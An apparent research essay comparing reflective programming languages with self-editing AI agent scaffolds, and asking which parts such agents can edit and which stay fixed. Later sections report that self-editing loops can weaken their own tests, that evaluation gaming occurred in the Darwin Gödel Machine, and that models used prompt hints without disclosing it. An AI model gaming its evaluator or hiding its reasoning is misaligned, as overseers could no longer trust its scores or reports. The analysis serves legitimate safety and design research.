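Speed is a weaker reason to fix a level because it depends on what compilers can do. Pressler and Buckley considered having Java assume that final fields never change and undo its optimisations whenever one did, as its compiler already does with other assumptions. They decided this might not be enough because they want future versions of Java to reuse optimisations from one run of a program in the next. The earlier results with Purple and inline caches also suggest that better compilers can make an open level acceptably fast.

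Security poses a harder choice, because a level can't be fully open and also provide a guarantee. JavaScript's designers didn't let handlers intercept `===`, because a program that used `===` to check whether it had the right object could then get its answer from an impostor's handler. They compromised on frozen properties by letting the handler run but having the runtime check what it returns.

The harm that openness does to encapsulation and readability depends largely on whose programs it affects, so the same degree of openness can be reasonable in one language and excessive in another. Deep reflection in Java made every final field untrustworthy, although few programs used it to change one. A CLOS metaclass affects only the classes that name it and their subclasses, so a strange one causes fewer problems for other programmers.

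### The case for leaving more open

Nicolajsen disputes the assumption that a language should be immutable once its designers have finished it. He cites Wegbreit, who wanted users to be able to modify a language as well as add to it, and Guy Steele, who argued that designers should plan for a language to grow. His literature review shows that the idea has a long history, but it doesn't test whether open languages lead to better programs.

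Bracha and Ungar also hoped for a mirror system that would let programs inspect themselves, modify themselves and change the rules of the language. CLOS already supported all three, but it didn't keep reflection separate from ordinary code. Among the mirror systems, Strongtalk didn't let programs change the language's rules, and Self offered very little support for it. Bracha and Ungar left building such a system to future research.

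JavaScript's proxies solved part of the problem. Van Cutsem and Miller applied the principle of keeping reflection separate to code that changes an object's behaviour. An older extension in Mozilla's version of JavaScript had put the intercepting function on the object itself, under the name `__noSuchMethod__`, so an ordinary method with that name would have taken over the object's behaviour by accident. Proxies keep such functions on the handler, so an object can have a property called `get` without it being mistaken for one of them.

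Java's restrictions also drew opposition. Dan Heidinga, an engineer at Red Hat, questioned the reasoning behind them in a mailing-list message, *JEP draft* (Heidinga, 2023). The proposal had compared code without strong encapsulation to a castle in the sand, which Heidinga found hard to reconcile with Java's almost 30 years of success.

Pressler (2023) replied that the old rules had worked when Java changed slowly and its designers wrote most of the runtime in C++, where Java programs couldn't easily interfere with it. Java now changes faster, and its designers are writing more of the runtime in Java itself. This makes the restrictions more important, because programs can use reflection to access the runtime's code as well as a user's classes.

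## How well do language levels correspond to the parts of an agent?

An agent's scaffold is exposed in much the same way as Java's runtime. It is made of ordinary files that a language model can read and write, so the agent can change nearly all of it unless someone prevents it. The model's weights are a different kind of object and cause most of the difficulty in comparing agents with reflective languages.

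### Matching parts to levels

The table below matches the parts of a coding agent to parts of a reflective language. Each part goes one level above whatever it handles as data, as in 3-Lisp's tower. These levels are an interpretation, and other assignments would be reasonable.

| Part of the agent | Nearest counterpart | Level | Where the match is weak |
|---|---|---|---|
| Task behaviour: the commands it runs for one job | the user's program | 0 | the model makes up the commands as it goes |
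| Tools | procedures in the program's environment | 0 | the model also relies on a description in English |
| System prompt | interpreter rules that a program can replace, as in Black | 1 | the text has no exact semantics |
| Control loop | NORMALISE and REDUCE | 1 | the model makes many of the decisions |
| Procedure that proposes edits | code that handles the interpreter as data | 2 | it rewrites level 1 but doesn't run it |
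| Evaluator | JavaScript's check on a proxy's answers | 2 | it tries a sample of tasks, while JavaScript checks every read of a frozen property |
| Model | the machine-code interpreter G | none | no readable text describes what it does |
| Machine: Python, operating system, hardware | the hardware that runs G | none | the match is close |

The rows for tools and the control loop cover very different designs. *Inside the Scaffold* (Rombaut, 2026) compares the source code of 13 open-source coding agents, which have between 0 and 37 tools each. At one extreme of control-loop design, the code runs a fixed series of stages and so determines what happens next, much as REDUCE does. Seven of the agents rely mainly on a loop in which the model picks an action, receives the result and picks another, so the model does much of the interpreter's work and the control loop only carries out its choices.

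Continuations, which represent the work a program has left to do, have no clear counterpart in an agent. The conversation so far, which the loop sends to the model at each call, records what has happened. The remaining work usually exists only as a plan in words, and nothing forces the model to follow it.

### Two edits to a small agent

In *Live-SWE-agent*, Xia, Wang and colleagues (2025) describe an agent simple enough to try the table on. They started with a scaffold of about 100 lines, in which the model can only run shell commands, and added instructions for writing new tools as scripts. After every step, the control code also adds a message prompting the model to consider whether a new tool would help.

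One of the tools the agent wrote is a script that replaces text in a file and prints a warning if the text isn't there. The standard shell command, `sed`, reports success even when it finds nothing to replace, so the model may carry on as if it had fixed something. The agent can run its script from the next step onwards. It has added a procedure at level 0 of the table, and the control loop at level 1 runs the script like any other shell command. A Lisp programmer would call this ordinary programming, because defining a new procedure doesn't change the interpreter. Adding the script becomes a self-edit only if the agent keeps it for later tasks.

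The message after each step is part of the level 2 rule for choosing edits. Xia and colleagues found that the agent needed this reminder to design useful tools. They kept the message fixed. If the agent could change it to "write a tool only after the same operation has failed twice", no existing tool would change, and the next step might look the same. But `sed` reports success even when it changes nothing, so the agent would never count two failures or write a tool that warns when an edit has had no effect.

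A bad tool causes errors in the tasks that use it, and someone can trace those errors to the script. A bad rule for choosing edits is harder to trace because it leads to poor or missing tools, perhaps many tasks later, and a missing tool leaves no error message.

### Edits take effect, though often later

Scaffold edits meet Smith's requirement that changing a system's description should change the system. *Self-Harness* (Zhang, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) kept the model and the evaluator fixed while the model revised its own scaffold, then tested the result on Terminal-Bench 2.0, a set of command-line tasks. On tasks whose records the model never saw, the pass rate rose from 40.5% to 61.9% for one model and from 42.9% to 57.1% for another. The same tasks helped decide which edits to accept, so the gains on new tasks may be smaller. Even so, increases of this size are hard to explain without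 the edits, because the weights were fixed.

The delay before a change takes effect varies. A new script in Live-SWE-agent is available at the next step, while an accepted edit in Self-Harness applies from the next round. The delay is shorter in 3-Lisp and Black, where a change can affect the next expression.

Some scaffolds also resemble a metaobject protocol. According to *Harnesses That Improve Themselves* (2026), a survey of such systems, some provide hooks, where the agent can attach a small function to run before the model's turn, after a tool call or before the agent stops. The agent can change what happens at those points without editing the main loop, much as the `:before` method added logging in CLOS.

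The problem of combining extensions also applies to agent scaffolds. Lin, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *Agentic Harness Engineering*, divided a scaffold into seven kinds of component, each in its own files, so that an agent could edit one without editing the others. This made edits easy to locate and undo, but their effects still weren't independent. After ten rounds of edits, they put the new versions of four components into the original scaffold one at a time. Memory, tools and middleware (code that runs between the model and its tools) raised the score by 5.6, 3.3 and 2.2 percentage points, a total of 11.1, but the complete new scaffold raised it by only 7.3. Lin and colleagues attribute this to duplicated work, since several components independently made the agent recheck its results.

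### The tower stops at the model

Someone could give the small agent a rule for revising its rule for choosing edits, then a second rule for revising the first. Each would add a level, but the same frozen model would apply all of them.

3-Lisp's levels also depend on one closed program, the machine-code interpreter G. But G does only what the published text of NORMALISE and REDUCE describes, and a program that needs a different rule can run an altered copy of that text. Nobody has such a text for a language model, so the agent can't print the model as Python code, change one line and run the result.

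The model is also like a 3-Lisp primitive such as addition, because every level uses it without defining it. An agent's procedure for choosing edits calls the model to make a judgment, and a procedure for improving that procedure would call the model again. But addition is a small operation with an exact specification, while the model makes most of an agent's decisions. An agent with access to every file in its scaffold can affect those decisions only indirectly, through what the model reads and what the code does with its output.

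### The same prompt under different models

Anyone who knows Black can work out what a new `base-apply` will do by reading it, but reading a new system prompt is not a reliable way to predict its effect, because the effect depends on the model.

In *Surrogate Fidelity*, Chlenski, Carmichael and colleagues (2026) used yes-or-no questions about short passages to measure this dependence. They removed one sentence of the prompt at a time and recorded how far each of 11 models shifted towards yes or no. On a scale where 1 means complete agreement, the typical pair of models scored 0.72 for their answers but only 0.45 for the effects of removing sentences. Two models can therefore give the same answer while depending on different parts of the prompt. The size of the difference may not carry over to an agent's standing instructions, because the study used reading questions.

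*Towards Identity-Preserving LLM Agents under Model Transition* (2026) has a closer test, in which three models ran with the same stored agent state and had compliance rates of 97.1%, 94.5% and 93.8%. The 3.3-point gap between the highest and lowest was statistically significant but small. The stored state most influenced the model with the highest rate and barely affected the one with the lowest.

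A scaffold can still help when the model changes. The instructions and reminders in Live-SWE-agent improved results by 3.2 to 4.8 points with all four models that Xia and colleagues tried. Lin and colleagues developed their scaffold with GPT-5.4, and it also improved the results of models from three other families by 5.1 to 10.1 points. Much of that scaffold was code, which Python runs the same way whichever model calls it. The new system prompt alone lowered GPT-5.4's score by 2.3 points. Lin and colleagues conclude that code and stored facts transfer better than written strategy, but they didn't test the prompt alone on other models.

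Language designers could promise that a program would behave the same on any correct implementation. A scaffold's author can promise this of a tool's code but not of a prompt, so the author has to retest the prompt with each new model.

### Can a model describe itself accurately?

An agent's source files are nearly as reliable as the records a debugger reads, which Smith called "always true". The files describe what the scaffold will do the next time it starts, though an older version may still be running. No file describes the model as reliably. The agent has only what the model writes about itself, which could be false without affecting how the model runs.

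*Identifying Introspection From the Inside* (2026) sets two conditions for counting a model's statement about itself as introspection. The statement must match what the model does, and it must arise from the process it describes. The second condition is one half of Smith's causal connection, the link from the system to its description. A model could meet only the first condition by repeating something true that it had read about models in general.

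Some experiments support the idea that models have a degree of self-knowledge. *Me, Myself, and π* (2026) reports that leading models have some access to their own tendencies that an outside observer lacks, although this ability doesn't transfer easily between tasks or models. *Agentic Large Language Models* (2026), a survey, calls the overall evidence mixed and describes tests in which researchers put hints about the answer in a prompt. The models used the hints, but their written reasoning disclosed this in only a minority of cases.

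Singh, Linzen and Ravfogel (2026) are more sceptical in *Can LLMs Introspect?*, and they themselves draw the comparison with reflective languages. Every language model uses its activations, the numbers it computes while processing text, just as every program uses the values in its memory. Singh and colleagues ask whether the model also represents these activations as its own states, as a reflective program can.

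Singh and colleagues re-examined two kinds of experiment. In one, a model learns to predict labels that researchers have derived from its activations. Simple classifiers that saw only the input did as well as the models, so success didn't require access to the activations. In the other, researchers add a pattern for some concept to the activations and ask the model whether anyone has interfered. Singh and colleagues added trials in which only the prompt pushed the model towards the concept. Four open models often reported interference in those trials too, so they seemed to be detecting something unusual rather than a change to their activations.

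Rubin, Timmel and colleagues (2026), in *A Closer Look at Language Model Introspection*, asked models which of nine sentences researchers had disturbed in this way. Early in training, a simple classifier reading the activations of a 32-billion-parameter model was right 98.3% of the time, while the model's own answers were at chance (11.1%). By the end of this training the model was right 89.6% of the time, but only 37.7% when the researchers made the disturbance at a later layer. The classifier did better than chance even on a network with random weights. The location of the disturbance is therefore easy to recover from the activations, and reporting it doesn't show that a model can describe its reasoning.

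None of these tasks is much like editing a scaffold. Predicting what an edit will do is a more useful ability for a self-editing agent, and Lin and colleagues measured it directly. Before each round, their agent listed the tasks it expected its edits to fix and those it thought they might break. Of the expected fixes, 33.7% occurred, and the agent had listed 51.4% of the tasks that were actually fixed, about five times as good as guessing. For breakages, the figures were 11.8% and 11.1%, only about twice as good as guessing. The results come from a single run with one model, but they suggest that an agent may have good reasons for an edit and still fail to predict most of the tasks it breaks.

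### When the editor is part of the system

A person outside the program writes a CLOS metaclass, decides what the extension is for, reads the rules and tries it out. In Self-Harness, the model proposes changes to the scaffold it is running under, so a fault in the scaffold can affect the attempt to repair it. For example, if the control code cut off long error messages, the model might never see the text that would reveal the fault. Self-Harness reduces this risk by having a separate evaluation system collect the failures and group them by cause.

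In Black, an intact `base-apply` one level up lets a programmer repair a faulty one. An agent has no such backup unless someone has kept the old scaffold or runs the editing procedure under a different scaffold.

A model can also write an edit without trying it. *Harness-R1* (2026) reports that when strong models edited a scaffold this way, their changes were valid and looked sensible, but the results were unstable and some changes lowered performance. The models could not tell which edits helped without running the agent again. Human programmers have the same limitation, but they can quickly check a new logging class by watching it run, whereas testing an agent's edit may take dozens of trial tasks.

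### A formal model of self-editing programs

Zhang, Yuan and Zhang (2026), in *Self-Referential Introspection in Large Language Models*, ask what a program needs in order to keep improving itself. The first obstacle is that no finite program can contain a complete copy of its own text, because the copy would be as long as the whole. The usual solution is to store a description and use it twice. This line of Python, slightly shortened from theirs, prints itself exactly:

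`c = 'c = %r; print(c %% c)'; print(c % c)`

The string `c` is a template for the whole line. The final `print` fills in the missing part by inserting a quoted copy of the template at `%r`.

Their self-editing program has the same structure, with a body that does the work and a description from which the program can rebuild its full text. In each round, the program recovers its text *e*, simulates itself for a limited number of steps (*f*), evaluates the simulation (*V*) and modifies the text (*M*):

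*e′* = *M*(*V*(*f*(*e*)))

The new program *e′* then takes over. Kleene's 1938 recursion theorem guarantees that such a program exists. By this theorem, if a computable procedure turns every program into another, some program behaves the same as its transformed version.

The paper's main theorems concern what these programs can change and what they need:

- *Completeness.* A program of this form can reach any other program through a finite series of edits, and no part of it is immune.
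- *Necessity.* A finite program that can deliberately edit any part of itself must contain a body, a description of that body and an interpreter that expands the description. This assumes that nobody supplies the program with its own text and that the program computes its own edits.
- *Limited foresight.* No procedure can decide correctly, for every possible successor, whether it performs well enough.

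The completeness result shows only what this form of program allows. The proof uses an evaluator that accepts everything and a modifier that tries every possible text in turn, so it doesn't show that a program can reach better versions by choosing good edits. The result also depends on being free to choose those two components, since a program whose modifier always returns the text unchanged fits the definition but never changes.

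Zhang, Yuan and Zhang draw a consequence for safety. If every part of the source is open to change, neither a rule written there nor the evaluator that enforces it is guaranteed to be protected. Only a boundary that the program cannot write to can protect the rule unconditionally. The example of the unchanging program also qualifies this point, since a particular program might never alter a particular rule. But someone would have to show that for each program, because a program's general form doesn't guarantee it.

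The paper also shows how a program can replace the code that does the editing. The program first stores the new code as inactive data, then transfers control to it, and finally overwrites the old code. A coding agent can do the same by writing a new control loop to a separate file and restarting from that file.

The necessity theorem doesn't apply directly to most coding agents. It assumes that nothing outside the system supplies the system's source text, but these agents read their source from files through the operating system. According to the paper, such a system doesn't need an internal self-description, but its self-modification isn't fully autonomous. Gödel Agent also falls short of full autonomy, because it rewrites its control code but not the model. A complete description of the model's weights would be far larger than the text a model can read at once.

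Zhang, Yuan and Zhang conjecture from this that a system needs a certain level of self-modelling, which they call the "introspection threshold", to sustain its own improvement without outside help. They call the self-knowledge of current models "quasi-introspection" and find no evidence that any model has crossed the threshold. The theorems don't prove the conjecture for language models, and they don't set a limit on agents that keep using outside tests, as all the successful systems in this section do.

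### Knowing one's situation

In 1984, Smith defined reflection as an agent's ability to reason about its own thinking and about its behaviour and situation in the world, which requires more than access to an interpreter. He built 3-Lisp as a limited first step and left sensors and physical actions out of his analysis.

Smith's *Computational Reflections* is about the foundations he thought computer science lacked. According to MIT Press's description, standard theory explains the mechanisms of computing but almost completely ignores meaning. In an endorsement of the book, the computer scientist Terry Winograd applies this criticism to generative AI, which he thinks manipulates symbols without representing lived meaning. Whether or not he is right, an agent can have an accurate copy of its code and still misunderstand where it is working.

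Zhang, Yuan and Zhang cite a 2024 benchmark on which the best models of the time did much worse than people at recognising their own outputs and the setting they were running in. Current models are far more capable, so the scores are out of date, but the ability still matters for self-editing. Suppose an agent changes its control loop to stop as soon as all the tests pass. This saves time on a benchmark, where success means passing the tests. In a customer's repository, the tests may cover only part of what the software has to do, so the same edit could make the agent stop too early. The agent can't tell which situation it is in by reading its own source code.

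## What can current agents edit in themselves, and what stays fixed?

Six self-editing systems from 2025 and 2026 each keep different parts fixed. The Self-Improving Coding Agent wrote itself a tool for locating names in code. *Darwin Gödel Machine* (Zhang, Hu and colleagues, 2025) describes a coding agent that produces many versions of itself and keeps an archive of them. *Hyperagents* (Zhang, Zhao and colleagues, 2026) extends that design to tasks other than coding. Live-SWE-agent writes tools in the middle of a task, and Self-Harness has a model revise its own scaffold between rounds of tests. *Infinity Machine* (Ganesan, 2026) describes the newest system, a research agent that one person ran from a laptop and a cloud account.

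All six leave the model's weights alone, so the table covers only the rest of each system.

| System | What it can edit | What stays fixed |
|---|---|---|
| Self-Improving Coding Agent (2025) | its whole codebase, including prompts, tools and the model that watches it work | the formula that picks the next agent; no full list given |
| Darwin Gödel Machine (2025) | the coding agent's prompts, tools and workflow | the step that writes editing instructions, the choice of parents, the archive, the benchmark |
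| Live-SWE-agent (November 2025) | scripts it writes as tools during a task | the control loop, the standing instructions, the reminder after each step |
| Hyperagents (March 2026, revised November 2026) | the agent that does the task and the agent that makes the edits | the evaluator, the task data, the number of rounds, the choice of parents (except in one experiment) |
| Self-Harness (June 2026) | declared settings in one file | the evaluator, the analysis of failures, the acceptance rule |
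| Infinity Machine (October 2026) | prompts, tools, skills, stored advice, the procedure for proposing edits | scorers, hidden data, the gate, the budget, the menu of search strategies |

The Self-Improving Coding Agent has the least explicit boundary. Two of its benchmarks were even part of the codebase that it edits. The clearest fixed part is the formula that Robeyns and colleagues used to pick the version that makes the next edit:

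*U* = 0.5 × score + 0.25 × (1 − cost / 10 dollars) + 0.25 × (1 − time / 300 seconds)

Cost and time count only up to set limits, and running out of time halves the total. An agent that fails a problem instantly and for free therefore gets 0.5, the same as one that solves it just within both limits. The agent could rewrite any of its tools, but this formula determined which rewrites later versions built on. Over 14 rounds, its score on 50 real software issues rose from 17% to 53%. On mathematics and science questions that its reasoning model already answered well, 10 rounds of edits made little difference.

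### The Darwin Gödel Machine's loop

The name refers to the Gödel machine, a theoretical program that rewrites itself only after proving that the change is an improvement. Zhang and colleagues considered such proofs impossible in practice and replaced them with tests. Each round has five steps:

1. Choose a parent. A rule outside the agent draws a version from the archive, favouring high scores and versions with few working descendants. Every version has some chance.
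2. Diagnose. A model reads the parent's code, the log of its work on one benchmark task, the patch it produced and the results of the hidden tests. It picks one improvement that should help with any codebase and writes it up as a GitHub issue, the kind of request that programmers file on a project.
3. Edit. The parent carries out the request as an ordinary coding job, except that the codebase is its own.
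4. Score. The new version tries 10 benchmark tasks. If it can still edit code, it tries 50 more, and the strongest versions go on to a larger set.
5. Archive. Any version that runs and can still edit code goes into the archive, even if it scored below its parent.

This system differs from the Self-Improving Coding Agent mainly by keeping weaker versions in an archive, whereas the Self-Improving Coding Agent always builds on its best version so far. The final agent in the main experiment descended from two versions, from rounds 4 and 56, that scored worse than their parents. In an experiment without the archive, each version built on the latest one, and a bad edit made every later improvement harder.

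After 80 rounds, the best version solved 50.0% of the tasks on SWE-bench, a collection of real software issues, up from 20.0%. On Polyglot, a set of exercises in several programming languages, the score rose from 14.2% to 30.7%. These scores are now out of date. The SWE-bench run used a 2024 version of Claude 3.5 Sonnet, and Live-SWE-agent reached 77.4% on the same benchmark in November 2025 with a newer model. But the edits still helped when the researchers switched the model to Claude 3.7 Sonnet. The original scaffold solved 19.0% of a 200-task sample, and the evolved one solved 59.5%. The useful edits were quite ordinary, such as letting the agent view a file by line range instead of all at once, or making several attempts at a task and having a model choose the best. A run on SWE-bench took about two weeks and, according to Xia and colleagues, cost around $22,000.

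The agent can rewrite the code that makes edits, but it has no access to the prompt used for diagnosis and for choosing which edit to make. That prompt is long, was written by hand for coding agents, and contains questions about GitHub issues and test results.

This mattered little while the task was coding. Editing a scaffold is also coding, so an agent that improves on the benchmark should also get better at editing itself. *Hyperagents* gives poetry as a counterexample. An agent that learned to write better poems would be no better at changing its own code, and a diagnosis prompt about GitHub issues would not help that agent.

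### Who improves the improver?

*Hyperagents* separates the task agent, which does the job that the benchmark measures, from the meta agent, which edits agents. If people write the meta agent and it can't change afterwards, the system can improve only in ways that this meta agent can find. A meta-meta agent could improve the meta agent, but its own design would then be the limit. Zhang and colleagues conclude that each addition only moves the problem up a level, which leads to an infinite regress.

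3-Lisp can skip most of its tower because the levels are identical. A tower of improvers can't do this, because each level is added to do something the level below cannot.

They solve this by putting the task agent and the meta agent into one program, called a hyperagent, and letting the meta agent edit every file in it, including its own. This is circular, like `standard-class` in CLOS, but a hyperagent needs no special case to avoid an endless loop, because the edits go into a copy. For example, the meta agent in version 12 writes version 13, including the meta agent that will write version 13's descendants. The result is a series of generations, each of which finishes before the next begins, rather than a stack of levels.

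The difference from the alternatives fits in three lines, simplified from the paper's pseudocode. Here `a` is the parent, `a0` is the very first agent and `child` is the new version:

```
child = a0.modify(a)               # fixed meta agent
child = a.modify(a, instruction)   # Darwin Gödel Machine
child = a.modify(a)                # hyperagent
```

In the first line, the original meta agent makes every edit, however much the task agent has changed. In the middle line, the parent edits itself, but a fixed step writes the instruction for that edit. In the last line, the parent decides on the edit and makes it.

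Robeyns and colleagues had already merged the two roles for coding tasks in 2025. Hyperagents are meant to work for any task, so they start with almost nothing task-specific. The first task agent makes a single call to the model and returns the answer. The first meta agent has a shell, a file editor, and the instruction "Modify any part of the codebase at" followed by the location. It can also read the results of earlier versions and see how many rounds remain.

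A bad edit can disable the meta agent, much as a faulty assignment in Black can cut a program off from the level where it could make repairs. If a version can no longer produce working descendants, the archive still holds older versions that can serve as parents.

Merging the two agents removes the tower of improvers, but the system still needs a fixed part. An ordinary program chooses the parents, runs the tests and counts the rounds, and no hyperagent can edit it.

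### When the meta agent can edit itself

The main experiment gave each system two tasks at once, for 100 rounds. In paper review, the agent reads a machine-learning paper and predicts whether a conference accepted it. In the robot task, it writes a reward function, the formula that scores a simulated four-legged robot's movements while the robot learns. The agents practised on rewards for walking forward, and the final test asked for rewards that would raise the robot's body as high as possible. Zhang and colleagues ran each method five times and report the median on test tasks:

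| Method | Paper review | Robot task |
|---|---|---|
| Starting agent | 0.0 | 0.060 |
| Hyperagents | 0.710 | 0.372 |
| Hyperagents with the first meta agent making every edit | 0.0 | 0.213 |
| Hyperagents without an archive | 0.0 | 0.116 |
| Darwin Gödel Machine as published | 0.0 | 0.0 |
| Darwin Gödel Machine with its diagnosis prompt rewritten by hand | 0.590 | 0.348 |

The rise from 0.0 to 0.710 overstates how much the agent's judgment improved. Zhang and colleagues point out that the starting agent scored zero because its answers were not in a format the scoring program could read, so part of the early improvement came from learning the format. One version accepted 99% of the papers and was right 49% of the time, so about half the papers in that sample were acceptances. This suggests that an agent with the right format and no judgment would score about 0.5, which makes the improvement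 in judgment closer to 0.2 than to 0.7. A reviewer prompt that other researchers had written by hand scored 0.630.

The fixed meta agent's median of 0.0 over five runs means that at least three runs never got an answer accepted, even after 100 rounds. So the comparison mainly shows that the bare initial meta agent was poor at finding and fixing a formatting fault. The robot task is a fairer test of the design because the starting agent could already score a little. Hyperagents reached 0.372 on it and the fixed meta agent reached 0.213, a statistically significant difference.

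Hyperagents had no significant lead over the hand-customised Darwin Gödel Machine on either task. In coding, they did about as well as the original Darwin Gödel Machine, improving from 0.084 to 0.267 on Polyglot. These results are evidence that an editable meta agent can replace a person who would otherwise rewrite the diagnosis prompt for each new task, but not that it produces better agents than that person would.

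Most of the edits to the meta agent added record-keeping. In one run, without being told to keep notes, it wrote a class that stores each version's scores and compares recent averages with older ones. It also added a memory file for conclusions. There it noted that version 55 judged 63% of papers correctly but rejected too many, while version 64 was better balanced at 61%. It later noted that the next change had over-corrected, so that version 66 accepted 94% of papers and its accuracy fell to 52%. The meta agent then rewrote the review prompt so that borderline papers were rejected by default.

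### Moving the improver to a new task

If the meta agent had really become better at improving agents, the skill should carry over to a task it had never seen. Zhang and colleagues tested this on grading, where the agent has to mark a solution to an olympiad mathematics problem as incorrect, partial, almost correct or correct.

From each of the five earlier runs, they took the version whose descendants had improved the most in the fewest steps. They sorted all the edits in that version's history by file, so they could carry over the edited task agent, the edited meta agent, both or neither. They then kept the meta agent fixed for 50 rounds and measured how much the best new task agent improved on the starting one.

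| Carried over | Gain in each of five runs | Median |
|---|---|---|
| Neither | 0.00, 0.01, 0.00, 0.00, 0.13 | 0.0 |
| Task agent only | 0.56, 0.10, 0.00, 0.00, 0.19 | 0.100 |
| Meta agent only | 0.66, 0.63, 0.57, 0.55, 0.62 | 0.620 |
| Both | 0.63, 0.63, 0.60, 0.54, 0.63 | 0.630 |

The paper's strongest result is that every run with the edited meta agent alone gained at least 0.55, while only one run with the edited task agent alone gained that much (0.56). The hand-customised Darwin Gödel Machine had a median gain of 0.0 on the same test, so its good scores had depended on the customised prompt.

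The starting agents again scored about zero because they had not yet learned how to present a grade, so the gains again include learning the format. It is also unclear how much the head start matters in the long run. Zhang and colleagues ran the full system, with an editable meta agent, on grading for 200 rounds. It reached 0.640 when it began from the earlier runs and 0.610 when it began from scratch, not a significant difference. Experience from other tasks seems to have saved time without producing a clearly better grader.

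Progress also levelled off within a few hundred rounds. Zhang and colleagues say they have not shown unlimited or accelerating improvement, and suggest the fixed tasks and scoring may be part of the reason.

### Opening the choice of parents

Zhang and colleagues do not let a hyperagent edit the "evaluator, task data, the underlying FM, the outer iteration budget" or, in the main experiments, the rule for choosing parents. FM stands for foundation model, here the frozen language model. They fixed these parts "to ensure safety, prevent evaluation gaming, and keep runs comparable". They add that every real system has some boundary, if only its hardware, and that later work should let agents edit more of the system.

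In an appendix, they opened one item on the list. The normal rule gives each version in the archive a weight, and its chance of becoming a parent is proportional to that weight:

weight = 1 / (1 + *e*^(−10(*s* − *m*))) × 1 / (1 + *n*)

Here *s* is the version's score, *m* is the average of the three best scores, and *n* is the number of its working children. If *m* is 0.6, a version that scores 0.6 and already has four working children gets 0.5 × 1/5, or 0.10. A version that scores 0.4 and has none gets about 0.12, so it is slightly more likely to be chosen. The rule favors versions with high scores, but each working child makes a version less likely to be chosen again.

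For the experiment, Zhang and colleagues replaced this rule with a random draw and let the newest hyperagent's code determine how to choose. In all five runs, the hyperagents took only a few rounds to replace the random draw with a standard formula from multi-armed bandit research, which adds a bonus for options tried less often. Later versions added bonuses for novelty and diversity, and some explored more when progress stalled.

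Averaged over the two tasks, the median was 0.428 with the random draw, 0.491 with the editable rule, and 0.532 with the original handmade rule. None of the differences was significant. Zhang and colleagues suspect that the self-written rules suffered because they were complicated and sensitive to their settings.

Making the rule for choosing parents editable was fairly safe. A poor rule wastes rounds, but it can't make a bad agent look good, because the evaluator still scores every version the same way. An editable evaluator could make a bad agent look good, but the experiment left the evaluator fixed.

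### Systems with less to edit

An agent can score well without being able to edit much of itself. Live-SWE-agent can change only its tools, and it needs no rounds of self-improvement before it starts work. On a set of 60 SWE-bench tasks, it solved 39, compared with 32 for the Darwin Gödel Machine and 30 for the Self-Improving Coding Agent. The sample is small, and Xia and colleagues took the other systems' results from earlier work rather than rerunning them. Still, the result suggests that a good model with a shell can make most of the tools it needs as it works.

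*Self-Harness* has the boundary that most resembles a metaobject protocol. It defines the whole scaffold in one file of short functions, each of which returns one setting, such as the system prompt, the memory files, the helper agents, the instructions for checking work or recovering from errors, or the policy for runtime limits. The model can change what these functions return. In one case, the runtime policy was off at the start, and the model MiniMax M2.5 turned it on with a limit of 50 tool messages. After reaching that limit, the agent gets a warning that it seems stuck and should take the smallest remaining step. The paper is unclear about tools, which it lists as editable but also describes as unchanged in its comparisons.

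To test an edit, the evaluator runs the old and new scaffolds on two sets of tasks, only one of which supplied the failures that the model studied. The system adopts the edit only if the number of solved tasks rises on at least one set and falls on neither. In tests of three models on three benchmarks, all nine final scaffolds beat the ones they started from. GLM-5 improved least on SWE-bench, from 52.0% to 55.5%, and most on AppWorld, a benchmark of errands that involve several apps, from 44.4% to 85.0%.

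If several edits pass in the same round, the system merges them. In the published algorithm, the merged scaffold enters the next round without having to pass the same rule. The paper reports that no adopted scaffold lowered either score, but edits that help separately can still interfere with each other, as they did when Lin and colleagues combined four improved components.

The step that proposes edits is less fixed than it looks. The model works under the current scaffold, so an edit to the system prompt also changes the instructions the model follows when proposing the next edit.

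### A boundary drawn around the grade

Ganesan divides the Infinity Machine into a genome, which the system may change, and a kernel, which it may not. Anything the agent could reasonably want to change goes into the genome, and anything that would let it change its own grade goes into the kernel. The genome includes the meta agent's prompt and procedure, so this system also has an editable improver.

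In six days in October 2026, agents running on Claude Sonnet 5.5 worked on fourteen research problems for about $180. They improved on the best published results for four open problems in quantum information. For one, they found a circuit with 44 gates, the same number as the previous best, but six layers instead of eight.

The original genome produced every discovery, so none came from self-improvement. The system made one edit to its genome that reached the gate. For that edit, it reviewed 16 of its own runs and wrote four pieces of advice, such as to check earlier notes before repeating a search. The gate compared the edited system with the old one on two small sets of programming tasks. The score rose from 0.927 to 0.944 on one and stayed at 1.000 on the other. The gate rejected the edit because the cost was 2.02 times as high, above the limit of 1.5.

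Ganesan acknowledges that the operator's own changes mattered a lot. Each agent starts with a named search strategy from a menu in the kernel. Ganesan wrote the first menu for optimisation problems, where advice like "simplify and harden" makes sense. On a problem where the starting solution was already the world record, one agent followed this advice and polished the record instead of searching for anything new. After Ganesan wrote new strategies for mathematics, an agent in the next session found a way to write a certain quantum state with ten terms instead of twelve.

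The menu of strategies arguably belonged in the genome under Ganesan's rule, because a strategy affects how an agent searches and no choice of strategy would let the agent alter a score. Ganesan plans to have the next version propose its own strategies, subject to the gate. A programming language's fixed list of compiler hints has the same weakness as a fixed menu.

### Are these the language designers' reasons?

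The evaluator is protected from the agent's edits for security, which is also why JavaScript's designers didn't let proxy handlers intercept `===`. An agent's score is informative only if the agent can't rewrite the evaluator that produces it.

But the threat is different. JavaScript has to allow for a handler that someone else wrote, perhaps with bad intentions. A self-editing system can weaken its own test without anyone intending it, because the loop keeps whatever scores well, and weakening the test raises the score just as improving the agent does. Gaming of this kind has already occurred in the Darwin Gödel Machine, even though its benchmarks were fixed.

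The need to keep runs comparable closely resembles a rule in CLOS, where the system may reuse a saved list of methods only while the things the list depends on stay the same. An archive also stores results, and version 12's score can be compared with version 80's only if the evaluator, the tasks and the model have not changed in between. If a hyperagent could edit the evaluator, each edit would make all the old scores stale, and the system would have to retest the whole archive before choosing a parent.

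The weights stay fixed for two reasons. *Darwin Gödel Machine* discusses agents that rewrite their own training scripts, but leaves this out because training a model takes so much computing power. Like the concern about speed in Java, this reason weakens as the technology improves. The second reason is that an agent can't revise weights line by line, as it can revise text. Cheaper hardware won't change that, just as it would not have given Smith the theory of processes that 3-Lisp lacked.

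Termination is the only reason a reflective language must keep some part closed, and it hardly affects these boundaries. Python and the frozen model already provide a bottom layer that runs without further interpretation, and the limit on the number of rounds ends the run. Readability also has less influence than it did in Java. Self-Harness calls for small edits, each with a written record, so that people can follow them, but it doesn't close any part of the scaffold for that purpose.

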